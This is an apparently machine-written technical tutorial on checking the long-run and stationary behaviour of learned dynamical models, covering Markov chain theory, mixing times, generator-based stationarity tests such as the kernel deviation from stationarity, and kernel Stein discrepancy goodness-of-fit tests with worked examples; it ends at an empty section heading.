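# Verifying the stationary distribution and long-run behaviour of learned dynamical models

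## What it means for a learned model to have the right long-run behaviour

A learned dynamical model is fitted at least partly to data, and its output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. Climate emulators, learned simulators of fluid flow, and robots under a learned control policy all run this way. Developers mostly test such systems on predictions a few steps ahead, or on average reward, and then run them for much longer. Verifying long-run behaviour means checking which states the system occupies after thousands or millions of steps, in what proportions, and whether that depends on where it started.

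Short tests cannot establish that a model has the right long-run behaviour, because one model can be more accurate than another ten steps ahead but less stable over many steps. Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, trained six designs of world model (a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, given an action) on images from twelve simulated control tasks. The design with a plain Gaussian transition had the smallest mean squared error ten steps ahead, 0.071 against 0.127 for a design that preserves a fixed distribution by construction. After 100,000 steps, only 51% of the Gaussian design's runs still had finite, bounded values, while every run of the distribution-preserving design did. The designs also differed in how well they fitted the data, so the comparison does not show what caused the difference in stability.

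Short tests can miss long-run failures partly because a small chance of failure at each step accumulates. *LongForcing* (2026), a paper on video world models, states as an identity that lengthening test runs from H₁ to H₂ steps exposes exactly those failures that first occur between H₁ and H₂. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drifting off at each step, a 100-step test catches the fault in 0.1% of runs, but 63% of runs go wrong over 100,000 steps.

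### A chain with two states

The vocabulary for long-run behaviour comes from the theory of Markov processes. A Markov process is a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. Its transition kernel is the conditional distribution P(next state | current state).

Suppose a delivery robot is either working or idle. Each minute, a working robot goes idle with probability 0.1, and an idle robot starts work with probability 0.3. These two numbers determine the whole kernel, since the robot otherwise stays in its current state. If the robot starts idle, the probability that it is working is 0.3 after one minute, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48 after two, 0.588 after three, and about 0.653 after four.

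The sequence climbs towards 0.75 and levels off there, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The distribution μ = (0.75 working, 0.25 idle) is stationary, meaning that one step of the dynamics leaves it unchanged. This is written μP = μ, where μP is the distribution one step after μ. Individual robots keep switching between working and idle, but the proportions stay about the same. In a fleet of 1,000 with 750 working, about 75 go idle each minute and about 75 start working again.

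Total variation distance can measure how far the robot's distribution at a given time is from the stationary distribution. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1, although some authors, including Du and Chen, double it. If the robot starts idle, the distance is 0.75 at first, and each step multiplies it by 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, giving 0.45, 0.27, 0.162 and so on. The mixing time is the number of steps needed to come within a stated distance of the stationary distribution from any start. The robot's mixing time is 3 minutes for a distance of 0.25, a common choice in textbooks, and 9 minutes for a distance of 0.01.

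### What has to count as the state

A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state. An environment has its own kernel P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the action a as well as the state s. Averaging over the policy's choices gives an ordinary transition kernel,

P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

and so a policy acting in an environment is a Markov process. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, build on a useful consequence. The state at a given moment is random, but its distribution follows a deterministic path once the starting distribution, the policy and the kernel are fixed.

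A stationary distribution depends on both the environment and the policy, because the transitions are averaged over the policy's actions. Checking a model under one policy therefore does not verify it under another. Du and Chen give the example of a system with states 0 and 1 whose next state is the action. If the policy chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the uniform distribution is stationary. If the action is always 0, the system moves to state 0 and stays there.

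The same formula applies to a learned world model, with the learned kernel replacing the real environment's. A simulator without actions is simpler. For example, in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems*, Li, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2021) trained a network to advance a turbulent flow by one fixed time step, then applied it repeatedly to its own output to predict arbitrarily far ahead. Their network is deterministic, so its kernel puts probability one on a single next state. Mathematicians call the stationary distribution of such a system an invariant measure.

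All of this holds only if the state includes everything that carries over from one step to the next and affects what follows. Consider an output that repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1. The output after a 0 can be 0 or 1, depending on the output before that 0, so the latest output alone is not a Markov process, but the latest two outputs together are. The state of a policy with recurrent memory must include that memory, and the state of a video model that conditions on its last 16 frames is all 16 frames. If the dynamics change with the season, the state must include the date, and if the system keeps learning while it runs, the state must also include its weights. A model that conditions on its entire history has a state that grows at every step, so the full state cannot have a stationary distribution, though the distribution of its most recent output might still converge.

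Omitting part of a model's state can invalidate a proof of convergence as well as a test. Du and Chen's proof requires fresh noise in every recurrent coordinate of the model, and they warn that deterministic memory kept outside those coordinates can prevent convergence.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who reports that a model has the right stationary distribution may mean any of the following:

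1. The intended distribution μ is stationary: μP = μ.
2. No other distribution is stationary.
3. From every start that matters in use, the distribution of the state approaches μ.
4. It gets close to μ within the time for which anyone will run the system.

These need separate evidence, and for each gap there is a chain with two states that falls into it.

A robot that stays in its starting state forever, whether working or idle, leaves every distribution over those states unchanged. It therefore passes a test of stationarity with no error, whatever the intended distribution is. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, a survey of the convergence theory behind Markov chain Monte Carlo, point out that such a chain always stays at total variation distance 1/2 from the uniform distribution. Less extreme versions of this failure are harder to spot.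 In another of their examples, the chain moves freely between states 1 and 2 but never enters or leaves state 3. The uniform distribution over all three states is stationary, but a run from state 1 never reaches state 3 and converges to probability 1/2 on each of the other two.

Now suppose the robot always switches state every minute. The only stationary distribution gives each state probability one half, since each step swaps the two probabilities and any other distribution would change. But a robot that starts out working is certain to be working at every even minute and idle at every odd one, so its distribution never converges. An average can hide this. If both states have the same cost, the expected cost is constant from the first minute. Shen and colleagues warn more generally that the expected cost can converge even when the distribution does not.

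The last gap appears when the robot switches with probability one in a million per minute, in either direction. Half and half is again the only stationary distribution, and this time the chain converges to it from any start. It takes about 350,000 steps to come within 0.25 and nearly two million to come within 0.01. A tester who watches for 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of seeing no switch, and would then reasonably conclude that the system has one regime instead of two.

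The table compares these chains with the original robot. Distances are in total variation, for the worst starting state. The target is (0.5, 0.5) for the first three chains and (0.75, 0.25) for the last.

| Chain | Stationary distributions | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | all of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always switches | one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
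| Switches once in a million steps | one | 0.4999 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Original robot | one | 5 × 10⁻²³ | effectively 0 |

After 100 steps the distance alone would not tell the first three apart.

Roberts and Rosenthal state a general theorem that a chain with stationary distribution μ converges to μ in total variation from almost every starting state if it is also irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means, roughly, that the chain can reach every region of appreciable size from any state, and aperiodic means that it does not cycle through separate groups of states in a fixed order. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not settle the fourth claim.

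The words "almost every" also need care, because they exclude a set of starts to which μ gives probability zero, and that set can be large. Roberts and Rosenthal describe a chain on the positive whole numbers that never leaves state 1 once it gets there. From any higher state x, it drops to 1 with probability 1/x² and otherwise moves up to x + 1. Its only stationary distribution puts all its probability on state 1, and the chain meets both conditions of the theorem. Yet the chance of never dropping to 1 is (x − 1)/x, which is one half from state 2 and 90% from state 10. The theorem still holds, because it covers only state 1 as a start. The same can happen with a learned model when its users start it from states that the intended distribution rules out, such as a sensor reading outside the range of the training data, so the third claim has to specify which starts matter.

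### Time averages, and a second distance

Often only one long run is available, so it is natural to average over it. A system is ergodic if time averages along a typical run equal averages over its stationary distribution. The robot that switches every minute is ergodic, since it spends half its time in each state, even though its distribution never converges. Roberts and Rosenthal show more generally that periodicity stops the distribution from converging but doesn't stop long-run averages from converging. The robot that never moves is not ergodic when the intended distribution is half and half. The robot that switches once in a million steps is ergodic, but a run has to last many millions of steps before the average is useful.

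For deterministic systems, ergodicity is usually an assumption. Li and colleagues note that it has been proved for the Lorenz-63 model, a simplified three-variable model of convection, but that the support is empirical for the fluid equations they study. Ergodicity is easier to prove when the dynamics include random noise.

Total variation distance ignores how far apart states are, which is a weakness when states are continuous quantities such as position or temperature. If a robot is exactly at 0 metres under one distribution and exactly 1 millimetre away under another, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the event "at 0" has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second. Likewise, a deterministic simulator that starts from a single state is at distance 1 from any smooth target density, however good the simulator is. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average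 distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so in the robot example it is 1 millimetre.

The total variation distance can also be small when the Wasserstein distance is large. Suppose one robot is always at 0 metres, and a second is at 0 metres with probability 99% and at 1,000 metres with probability 1%. The total variation distance between their position distributions is only 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is 10 metres. So a small total variation distance does not limit the error in an average of an unbounded quantity. Du and Chen make the same point about their own guarantee, which needs extra control of the moments when the state space is unbounded.

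### Requirements weaker than a target distribution

Many users do not have a full target distribution in mind. They may instead want the system to stay inside a set forever, return to a set infinitely often, or keep some long-run average below a bound. A system can meet some of these requirements and fail others. The original robot, for example, returns to work infinitely often with probability one, and its long-run share of idle time is 25%, which satisfies a limit of 30%. But it has no realistic chance of never going idle, since a working robot gets through 100 minutes without stopping only about once in 38,000 attempts.

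Matching a target distribution does not guarantee all of these. An ergodic system keeps returning to every region to which its stationary distribution gives positive probability, and its long-run time averages converge to the averages under that distribution. But a Gaussian target gives positive probability to every region of positive volume, so an ergodic system that matches it perfectly will eventually leave any bounded safe set. Averages can also omit relevant behaviour. Shen and colleagues give the example of a robot's mean velocity, which does not determine how often the robot exceeds a speed limit. A constant speed of 2 and an even split between 0 and 4 have the same mean, but only the second breaks a limit of 3.

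A requirement to enter a bounded set and remain there is often the easiest to establish. Li and colleagues consider systems whose state u satisfies

½ d‖u‖²/dt ≤ α − β‖u‖².

Whenever ‖u‖² exceeds α/β, the right-hand side is negative, so the state shrinks. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, every run ends up inside any ball around the origin with radius slightly more than 2. The paper calls such a ball an absorbing set. In its demonstration on a turbulent flow, a learned simulator blew up when trained without regard to this property and returned to the right region when trained with an added term that shrinks states far from the origin. This is an improvement, but having an absorbing set doesn't guarantee the right long-run behaviour, because a simulator that sends every state to zero also has one.

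A learned model can survive a long run and still have large errors in its long-run statistics. Du and Chen tested this by multiplying each output of the transition in their distribution-preserving models by 1.001 or 1.003, which breaks exact preservation. Every run still survived 100,000 steps, but the worst error in the second moment (the average squared size of the state) rose from 0.15 to 0.54 with the smaller multiplier and 6.9 with the larger.

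Papers that claim stability often do not specify which requirement they mean. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists claims of stability or consistency over about a minute, or 40 seconds in one case, but finds no common protocol for what counts as stable. Among the works it covers, it also finds no worst-case bound on how fast drift can grow.

### What a verifier may have in hand

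Which claims one can check depends a good deal on what information is available, and methods differ in what they ask for.

The model's equations are the most useful information a verifier can have. The developer of a neural simulator has them as the network's weights, but for a physical robot part of the kernel is unknown. A verifier who also has samples from the target distribution can test whether it is stationary without running the model. Lorch, Krause and Schölkopf (2024) do this in *Causal Modeling with Stationary Diffusions* for continuous-time models with random noise. They use the generator, an operator that gives the expected instantaneous rate of change of any suitable function of the state. They caution that such models may have more than one stationary density, so passing the test does not show that the target is the only one.

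Sometimes no samples from the target are available, but its density is known up to a constant factor that nobody can compute. Roberts and Rosenthal describe this as the normal situation in Bayesian statistics. The score, the gradient of the log density, is still available because the unknown factor becomes an additive constant in the logarithm, and its gradient is zero. For a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, the score is −x. Using the score, one can compare states from the model's own long run with the target without sampling from the target.

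Shen and colleagues observe that in practice the state distributions and the rule by which they evolve are generally unknown, and only finite trajectory data are available. The logged trajectories may also come from an older policy than the one in question, in which case the proportions of states in them are wrong for the newer policy and need correcting.

A verifier who has the system's equations but no target distribution can sometimes still prove that the system converges to a unique distribution, and how fast, without knowing what that distribution is. Determining whether it is the intended one requires a separate check.

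## Testing whether a distribution is stationary with the generator

One way to check whether a distribution μ is stationary is to draw states from μ, run the model for a single step from each, and see whether any average has changed. Let f be a test function, meaning a real-valued function of the state, and write (Pf)(x) for its expected value one step after state x. If μ is stationary, then

E_μ[Pf − f] = 0

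for every bounded f, where E_μ is the average over states from μ. The converse holds too, because the averages of all bounded functions determine a distribution.

For the delivery robot, let f be 1 when the robot is working and 0 when it is idle. Then Pf − f is −0.1 when working and 0.3 when idle. Under the stationary distribution (0.75, 0.25), these average to −0.075 + 0.075 = 0. Under an even split they average to 0.1, so the share of working robots would rise by ten percentage points in the first minute. One function is enough here because every other function of two states is a multiple of this one plus a constant. With continuous states, there are infinitely many functions to check.

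### The generator

Many models run in continuous time. A diffusion is a process of the form

dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dB,

where the drift b is the average velocity, B is Brownian motion (a continuous source of random noise), and σ sets the strength of the noise. Over a short time h the state moves by about b(X)h + σ(X)√h Z, where Z is a standard normal vector. The expected change in f follows from a second-order Taylor expansion. The term that is linear in Z averages to zero, but the squared noise is of order h and so survives. Dividing by h and letting h shrink gives the generator,

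Lf = b·∇f + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²f),

where ∇f is the gradient, ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lf does the job in continuous time that Pf − f does in discrete time.

If the process starts from a stationary μ, the average of f never changes, so E_μ[Lf] = 0. It is harder to show the converse, that μ is stationary if this identity holds. Let T_t f be the expected value of f after time t. The average of f changes at time t at the rate E_μ[L T_t f], so the identity has to hold for T_t f as well as for f, and T_t f is usually more complicated. The identity only needs to hold on a core, which is roughly a class of functions that can approximate any f in the generator's domain while their images under L approximate Lf. Lorch and colleagues take this result from Ethier and Kurtz's 1986 textbook *Markov Processes*.

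Econometricians have used the identity for decades. Scheinkman and Hansen (1995), in *Back to the Future*, derived moment conditions from it, which are equations that averages of data from a stationary process should satisfy. They used these conditions to build estimators and tests for continuous-time processes observed only at discrete times. Later work in the field mostly used a few hand-picked test functions.

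### A linear model with two possible faults

A few hand-picked functions are enough in simple cases. The following example comes from Bleile, Lumpp and Drton (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Stationary Diffusions with Stein-type Discrepancies*. The target is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance ½, or N(1, ½), and the model is

dX = −4(X − a) dt + s dB.

The model's stationary distribution is N(a, s²/8), so it matches the target when a = 1 and s = 2. The generator test can find these values without solving for the stationary distribution. For f = x, Lf = −4(x − a), and its average under the target is −4(1 − a). For f = x², Lf = −8x² + 8ax + s². Under the target, x averages 1 and x² averages 1 + ½ = 1.5, so the average of Lf is −12 + 8a + s².

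| Model | Residual of x | Residual of x² | Actual stationary distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, s = 2 | 0 | 0 | N(1, ½) |
| a = ¼, s = 2 | −3 | −6 | N(¼, ½) |
| a = 1, s = 1 | 0 | −3 | N(1, ⅛) |
| a = 1¼, s = √2 | 1 | 0 | N(1¼, ¼) |

In the second row, the residual of −3 for x is the rate at which the mean would start to fall if the model started from the target distribution. In the third row, the mean is right but the noise is too weak, which affects the residual for x² but not the one for x. In the last row, the errors in a and s cancel in the residual for x², so a test using only x² would have missed them.

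In practice, we estimate the averages from samples. With 1,000 independent samples from the target, the residual of x has a standard error of about 0.09. A residual of −3 is easy to detect, but a model with a = 1.02 has a true residual of 0.08 and would probably pass.

These two functions are sufficient only if the target is known to be normal. A uniform distribution with mean 1 and variance ½ also gives zero for x and x² under the correct model, although it is not stationary. Testing (x − 1)⁴ reveals this, because its residual is 4.8 rather than zero.

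Simulating the equation in discrete steps can also change its stationary distribution. The usual scheme adds b(X)h + σ(X)√h Z at each step, and for the correct linear model this gives a stationary variance of 1/(2 − 4h) instead of ½. The variance is 0.510 for a step of 0.01 and 0.625 for a step of 0.1, and for steps of 0.5 or more the simulation has no stationary distribution. The generator test gives zero in every case because it applies to the equation, not the code. The discrete test with Pf − f applies to the simulation as it will run.

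### Searching an infinite class of functions at once

Lorch and colleagues search over infinitely many functions instead of using hand-picked ones, and the search has an exact solution. The method starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two states are. For example, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2γ²) is a bump of width γ around y. Weighted sums of such bumps, and their limits, form a space of functions with an inner product ⟨f, g⟩ and a norm ‖f‖, which is large for functions that take large values or vary sharply. The inner product of f with the bump at y is f(y).

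Doubling f doubles its residual, so the search needs a limit on the size of f. The kernel deviation from stationarity (KDS) comes from the largest residual among functions of norm at most 1, the unit ball:

√KDS = sup { E_μ[Lf] : ‖f‖ ≤ 1 }.

The residual E_μ[Lf] is linear in f, and it is continuous in f if the drift, the noise and certain derivatives of the kernel are square-integrable under μ. The Riesz representation theorem then guarantees a unique function g, the representer, such that E_μ[Lf] = ⟨f, g⟩ for every f in the space. Setting f to k(·, y), the bump centred at y, gives g(y) = E_μ[L k(·, y)].

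Among functions of norm at most 1, the one with the largest inner product with g is g/‖g‖, and the product is ‖g‖. Lorch and colleagues call this function the witness. Its average rises fastest when the model starts from the target, so a plot of it helps to show where probability would begin to build up and where it would drain away. Squaring the norm gives the closed form

KDS = E[L_x L_x′ k(x, x′)],

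where x and x′ are independent draws from μ and the subscripts show which argument of the kernel L acts on.

An estimate requires only N samples from the target and the formulas for b and σ. It is the average of L_x L_x′ k over all pairs of distinct samples, or over N/2 disjoint pairs if N is too large to use them all. Both estimates are unbiased. Neither requires a rollout, so a model can be trained this way without differentiating through a long simulation.

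For the linear example, the KDS with a Gaussian kernel of width ½ works out as

KDS ≈ 5.72(a − 1)² + 0.215(s² − 4)².

The KDS is zero only for the correct model (taking s to be positive). The model with a = ¼ scores 3.22 and the one with s = 1 scores 1.93. With a width of 2, the scores fall to 1.61 and 0.24, so the wider kernel is much less sensitive to the wrong noise level. A KDS of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kernel. Lorch and colleagues tune the width, and warn that if the width is too small, the trained model may put all its probability on a small part of the data.

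### When a zero KDS proves stationarity

If the kernel's function space is too small, the KDS can be zero for a distribution that is not stationary. Lorch and colleagues show that three conditions rule this out, so that the KDS is zero if and only if μ is stationary. The kernel must belong to the Matérn family, a generalisation of the Gaussian kernel, with a smoothness parameter above 2. The drift and noise must be bounded. The matrix σσᵀ must be positive definite, so that noise acts in every direction from every state. These conditions suffice because the function space of a Matérn kernel contains every smooth function that vanishes outside a bounded region, and the conditions on drift and noise make those functions a core.

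Their experiments use noise that is constant and independent for each variable, so they satisfy the conditions on the noise, but they do not satisfy the other two conditions. They use the Gaussian kernel, and the zero function is the only function in its function space that vanishes outside a bounded region. The space does contain close approximations to other such functions, so a similar theorem probably holds, but the published proof does not cover this kernel.

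The drift is the more serious gap. One of their models has a linear drift. In the other, the drift of each variable x_j is the bounded output of a small neural network minus x_j. Both drifts grow without limit far from the origin, as does −4(x − a) in the example above. Lorch and colleagues argue informally that this should not matter, because a continuous drift is only unbounded at infinity and a stationary system is very rarely far from the origin. Bleile and colleagues acknowledge that their models break the same condition and repeat the argument. But the argument assumes that the system is stationary, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

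A counterexample shows that some condition on the drift is necessary. Schwank and Drton (2026), in *Non-parametric recovery of causal diffusion mechanisms from steady-state observations*, consider one-dimensional diffusions with constant noise and a target density p. They add c/p to the correct drift, for any constant c. This changes the residual of f by the average of (c/p)f′ under p, which is c∫f′(x)dx. The integral is zero for every smooth f that vanishes outside a bounded region, so the faulty model passes every test in the core. But they show that when c is not zero, the state has a positive probability of going to infinity in finite time.

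With the target N(1, ½) and c = 0.01, the extra term is only 0.018 at x = 1, where the target density is highest. At x = 4 it is about 144, while the restoring drift is −12. The total drift points outwards everywhere beyond x ≈ 3.5. That region has about 0.02% of the target's probability, so a test on 1,000 samples would most likely contain none from there.

Instead of boundedness, Schwank and Drton propose the milder condition that the average of |b| under the target is finite. Given suitable noise, this rules out escape to infinity, and it excludes the counterexample, since c/p has an infinite average. The linear and neural drifts meet the condition whenever the target has a finite mean. They also grow no faster than linearly, which is enough by itself to prevent escape in finite time, so the theorem probably extends to these models. This reasoning does not cover drifts that grow faster,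 such as one with cubic terms of the wrong sign.

### A cheaper test that is also stricter

The KDS is expensive because L takes two derivatives and acts on the kernel twice, so the formula contains fourth derivatives. Bleile and colleagues reduce the cost by replacing the gradient ∇f in the generator with an arbitrary vector field g:

Sg = 2b·g + tr(σσᵀ∇g).

When g is a gradient ∇f, Sg equals 2Lf. The Stein-type KDS is the square of the largest value of E_μ[Sg] over a unit ball of vector fields g. It is named after Stein discrepancies, in which the operator is built from the target and the samples come from the system under test. The new formula needs only second derivatives of the kernel.

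They timed one evaluation, including derivatives with respect to the drift and noise, on 1,000 random samples in 20 dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel it took 22 milliseconds on average, compared with 117 for the KDS. With the two other kernels they tried, it took 30 and 46 milliseconds, compared with 183 and 293 for the KDS.

However, the test no longer checks stationarity alone. The Stein-type KDS imposes more conditions than the KDS because most vector fields are not gradients. Bleile and colleagues prove that the Stein-type KDS is zero if and only if μ is stationary and the diffusion is reversible, meaning that a recording of the stationary process would look statistically the same played backwards. The proof again assumes a bounded drift and a sufficiently rich kernel.

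A rotating system in the plane illustrates the difference. Let the target be the standard normal distribution in two dimensions, and let the model have noise σ = √2 and drift

b(x, y) = (−x − ωy, −y + ωx).

The terms in ω make the state circulate around the origin. Circulation moves probability only along circles of equal density, so the target is stationary for every ω and the KDS is zero. But the vector field g = (−y, x), which is not a gradient, gives Sg = 2ω(x² + y²), which averages 4ω. The Stein-type test therefore rejects a model whose stationary distribution is right. A robot that walks forwards and an atmosphere with prevailing winds are also not reversible, so for such systems a positive result does not show that the distribution is wrong, although a zero is still good evidence that it is right.

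The two tests agree in one dimension, as long as the process cannot escape to infinity, because nothing can circulate on a line.

Bleile and colleagues also show that the Stein-type KDS is a convex function of the parameters when the drift is a weighted sum of fixed functions and σσᵀ is a non-negative weighted sum of fixed matrices. Any local minimum that gradient descent finds is then a global minimum. The original KDS is convex for the same models, since L is also linear in the weights. Neither result applies to a neural network, because its output is not linear in its weights.

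Convexity holds for the exact average over the target. For an estimate from samples, the proof guarantees convexity only with high probability, and only after adding a small multiple of ‖θ‖, the norm of the parameter vector. For this guarantee to be meaningful, the number of samples has to grow like d⁸, where d is the number of variables. Going from 2 variables to 20 multiplies the requirement by 100 million. This rate assumes that the number of fixed functions per variable is constant. A general linear drift needs d + 1 of them, so the requirement grows even faster. This is a worst-case bound, and training may work with far less data, but the bound would not explain why.

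### Experiments with 20 variables

Both groups developed their tests to train causal models, which predict how a system responds to an intervention. Lorch and colleagues generated random systems of 20 variables, in which each variable had about three direct links to others. Some were linear diffusions, and others were linear structural causal models, which are sets of simultaneous equations with noise and no explicit time. Both types had feedback loops. The remaining systems came from SERGIO, a gene expression simulator, and had no loops.

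They used 50 systems of each kind. For each system, they trained a diffusion on undisturbed data and on data from ten interventions, with 1,000 observations of each. In the linear systems, an intervention added a constant to one variable's equation. In SERGIO, it multiplied one gene's production rate by a factor between 2 and 10. Training minimised the KDS for 20,000 steps. They then simulated the trained diffusion under ten new interventions that affected other variables, and measured the Wasserstein distance between its samples and the true ones.

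On both kinds of linear system, the diffusions predicted the new distributions more accurately than five existing methods based on structural causal models. On the gene data, they were about as accurate as the best two of the five. Their advantage over those two was statistically significant for the Wasserstein distance but not for the error in the means.

Bleile and colleagues used the same experimental design to test the Stein-type KDS, counting only significant differences of at least 5%. By that standard, no method outside the diffusion family beat theirs. The original KDS beat it in one setting, on data from linear diffusions, and only in Wasserstein distance. On the gene data, the neural version of their method was among the best.

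These results show that training on the residual alone can produce a reasonable long-run distribution. They are weaker evidence for the residual as a test, since neither paper reports how closely a model's KDS tracks its Wasserstein distance from the truth. Lorch and colleagues also used long runs to choose the kernel width and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on complicated models), simulating candidate models and comparing them with held-out data. The stopping point of training may matter too. Schwank and Drton showed that the KDS can approximately recover a linear drift, but they used oracle stopping, which relies on the true drift to decide when to stop, and a user would not know the true drift.

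### What a zero residual leaves open

**Speed.** If E_μ[Lf] is zero, then E_μ[rLf] is also zero for any positive number r, and rL is the generator of the same diffusion running r times as fast. With r equal to one in a million, the linear example becomes dX = −0.000004(X − 1)dt + 0.002 dB, and its KDS is still exactly zero. From a distant start, its mean takes 250,000 time units to close 63% of the distance to the target's mean, compared with 0.25 time units for the original.

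Slowing a model down also lowers its KDS without correcting its errors, because the KDS is proportional to r². The faulty model with a = ¼ has a KDS of 3.22, but at a thousandth of the speed its KDS is about 0.000003. An optimiser can therefore reduce the KDS just by slowing the model down. Lorch and colleagues found that some trained models diverged in simulation despite a KDS near zero, and they suggest first checking whether the speed was left free. In the linear model, they fix the speed by setting the coefficient of each variable's dependence on itself to −1.

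At r = 0 the model does not move, so it leaves every distribution unchanged, like the robot that never changes state. Bleile and colleagues point out that setting all parameters to zero always minimises their objective, and they exclude this solution by fixing one parameter at a non-zero value. Someone checking a finished model cannot fix a parameter this way, but can repeat the test with a target known to be wrong, which a model that barely moves will also pass.

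**Uniqueness.** Consider the diffusion dX = (X − X³)dt + ½X dB, whose noise vanishes at zero. A run that starts on one side of zero stays on that side. Each side has its own stationary distribution, and every mixture of the two is also stationary. An even mixture therefore has zero residual, but no single run visits both sides. If the noise acts in every direction at every state, as in the KDS theorem, and the drift is reasonably smooth, a diffusion has at most one stationary distribution.

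**Convergence.** Even when the stationary distribution is unique and a convention fixes the speed, the residual does not determine how fast a model converges. Schwank and Drton start from the drift ∇log p, which is reversible and has stationary density p. They then mix in a second drift with the same stationary density. Every mixture has zero residual, but any amount of the second drift usually makes convergence strictly faster, as they show in simulations of a five-variable normal distribution. The Stein-type KDS would penalise these faster models.

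Convergence can also be too slow to be useful in practice. Let p be an even mixture of N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1), and let the model be dX = ∇log p(X)dt + √2 dB. Its noise is constant, p is its only stationary density, and the residual is zero for every function in the core. The state settles within either hump in about one time unit, but a run that starts at −5 takes more than 200,000 time units on average to reach 5.

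## Testing long-run samples against a target with Stein discrepancies

The KDS needs samples from the target and the model's equations. Sometimes a verifier instead has a formula for the target's score and a system that can only be run. For a learned simulator of a molecule at a fixed temperature, for example, physics gives the target density up to a constant as exp(−U/k_BT), where U is the energy, T the temperature and k_B Boltzmann's constant. The score is the force divided by k_BT, which is easy to compute, but drawing independent samples from the density is hard.

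### Stein's identity

Let p be a target density on the line, s = (log p)′ its score, and g a smooth function for which pg vanishes at both ends. Then the integral of (pg)′ over the whole line is zero. Since p′ = ps, the product rule gives (pg)′ = p(sg + g′), and so

E_p[s(X)g(X) + g′(X)] = 0.

For a standard normal target, s = −x. Taking g = 1 gives a mean of 0, and taking g = x gives an average X² of 1. If the simulator's states have mean 0 and variance 1.2, the residual for g = x is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

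In d dimensions, g is a vector field and the expression in the brackets becomes

Tg = s·g + ∇·g,

where ∇·g is the divergence of g. T is called the Langevin Stein operator. When g is a gradient ∇f, Tg is the generator of the diffusion dX = s(X)dt + √2 dB applied to f, and this diffusion has p as a stationary density. So the test applies the generator of a process known to be right to samples from a system that may be wrong.

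Charles Stein developed this approach in 1972 to prove that distributions converge. Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, describe how they had turned it into a measure of sample quality in 2015. Their Stein discrepancy is the largest value of |E[Tg]| over a class of vector fields, with the expectation taken over the samples. Computing the 2015 version meant solving a linear program. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation*, and Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton (2016), in *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit*, independently used the unit ball of a kernel function space instead. The residual is linear in g, so the argument behind the KDS gives a closed form here too. The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) satisfies

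KSD² = E[k₀(X, X′)],

k₀(x, y) = s(x)·s(y) k + s(x)·∇_y k + s(y)·∇_x k + tr(∇_x∇_y k),

where X and X′ are independent states of the system and k is short for k(x, y).

If the system's states have a density q with score s_q, subtracting Stein's identity for q gives

E_q[Tg] = E_q[(s − s_q)·g].

The KSD therefore depends only on how the two scores differ where the system spends time. If the target is N(0, 1) and the system produces N(m, 1), the scores differ by m everywhere. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, KSD² = m²/√3, so an error of 0.5 in the mean gives KSD² ≈ 0.144.

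### Deciding how large is too large

To estimate KSD² from n states, one averages k₀ over all n² pairs. The average is usually positive even for a correct system, because it includes the pair that each state forms with itself. In the normal example, these self-pairs add 2/n on average. A test has to know what values chance alone can produce, and their distribution has no convenient formula. Chwialkowski and colleagues approximate it with a procedure called the wild bootstrap:

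1. Compute k₀ for every pair of states and average the results.
2. Give each state a random sign, multiply each pair's k₀ by the product of its two signs, and average again. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Reject the system at the 5% level if the original average exceeds 95% of the signed ones.

If the system is correct, k₀ averages zero over independent pairs, so multiplying by random signs has little effect on the statistic's distribution. If the system is wrong, the average is positive and the random signs cancel it, so the original statistic is large compared with the values computed with random signs.

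With independent signs, this is valid only for independent samples. States from a single run are usually correlated, which makes their averages stray further from the target's by chance. Gao and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R*, simulated 400 states in the plane, each equal to 0.8 times the previous one plus fresh noise. For estimating the mean, this run is equivalent to about 44 independent samples. The stationary distribution was exactly the target, but independent signs gave a p-value of 0.0003. When they instead let the sign flip with probability 0.02 from one state to the next, so that neighbouring states mostly shared a sign, the p-value was 0.396.

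The proof for correlated runs assumes that the run is already stationary and that its correlations fade quickly. The flip probability must also suit the correlations, because if the signs flip too often, the signed averages come out too low and the test rejects correct systems. The p-value is therefore trustworthy only if the system mixes reasonably fast, which the verifier may also want to establish.

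Computation time can also be a problem, because a run of 100,000 states has ten billion pairs. Gao and Arias-Castro also provide a faster test that evaluates the residual at a few chosen locations, so its computation time grows only linearly with the number of states. In the more reliable version, the user sets aside part of the data to choose the locations, which leaves fewer states for the test itself.

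For targets defined through large differential equations, even the score may take too much computation to evaluate. Fisher and Oates (2022), in *Gradient-Free Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, replace it with the score of a simpler approximating density and correct for the difference with the ratio of the two densities. They prove that a small discrepancy can then be misleading unless the approximating density has tails at least about as heavy as the target's.

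### What a small KSD guarantees

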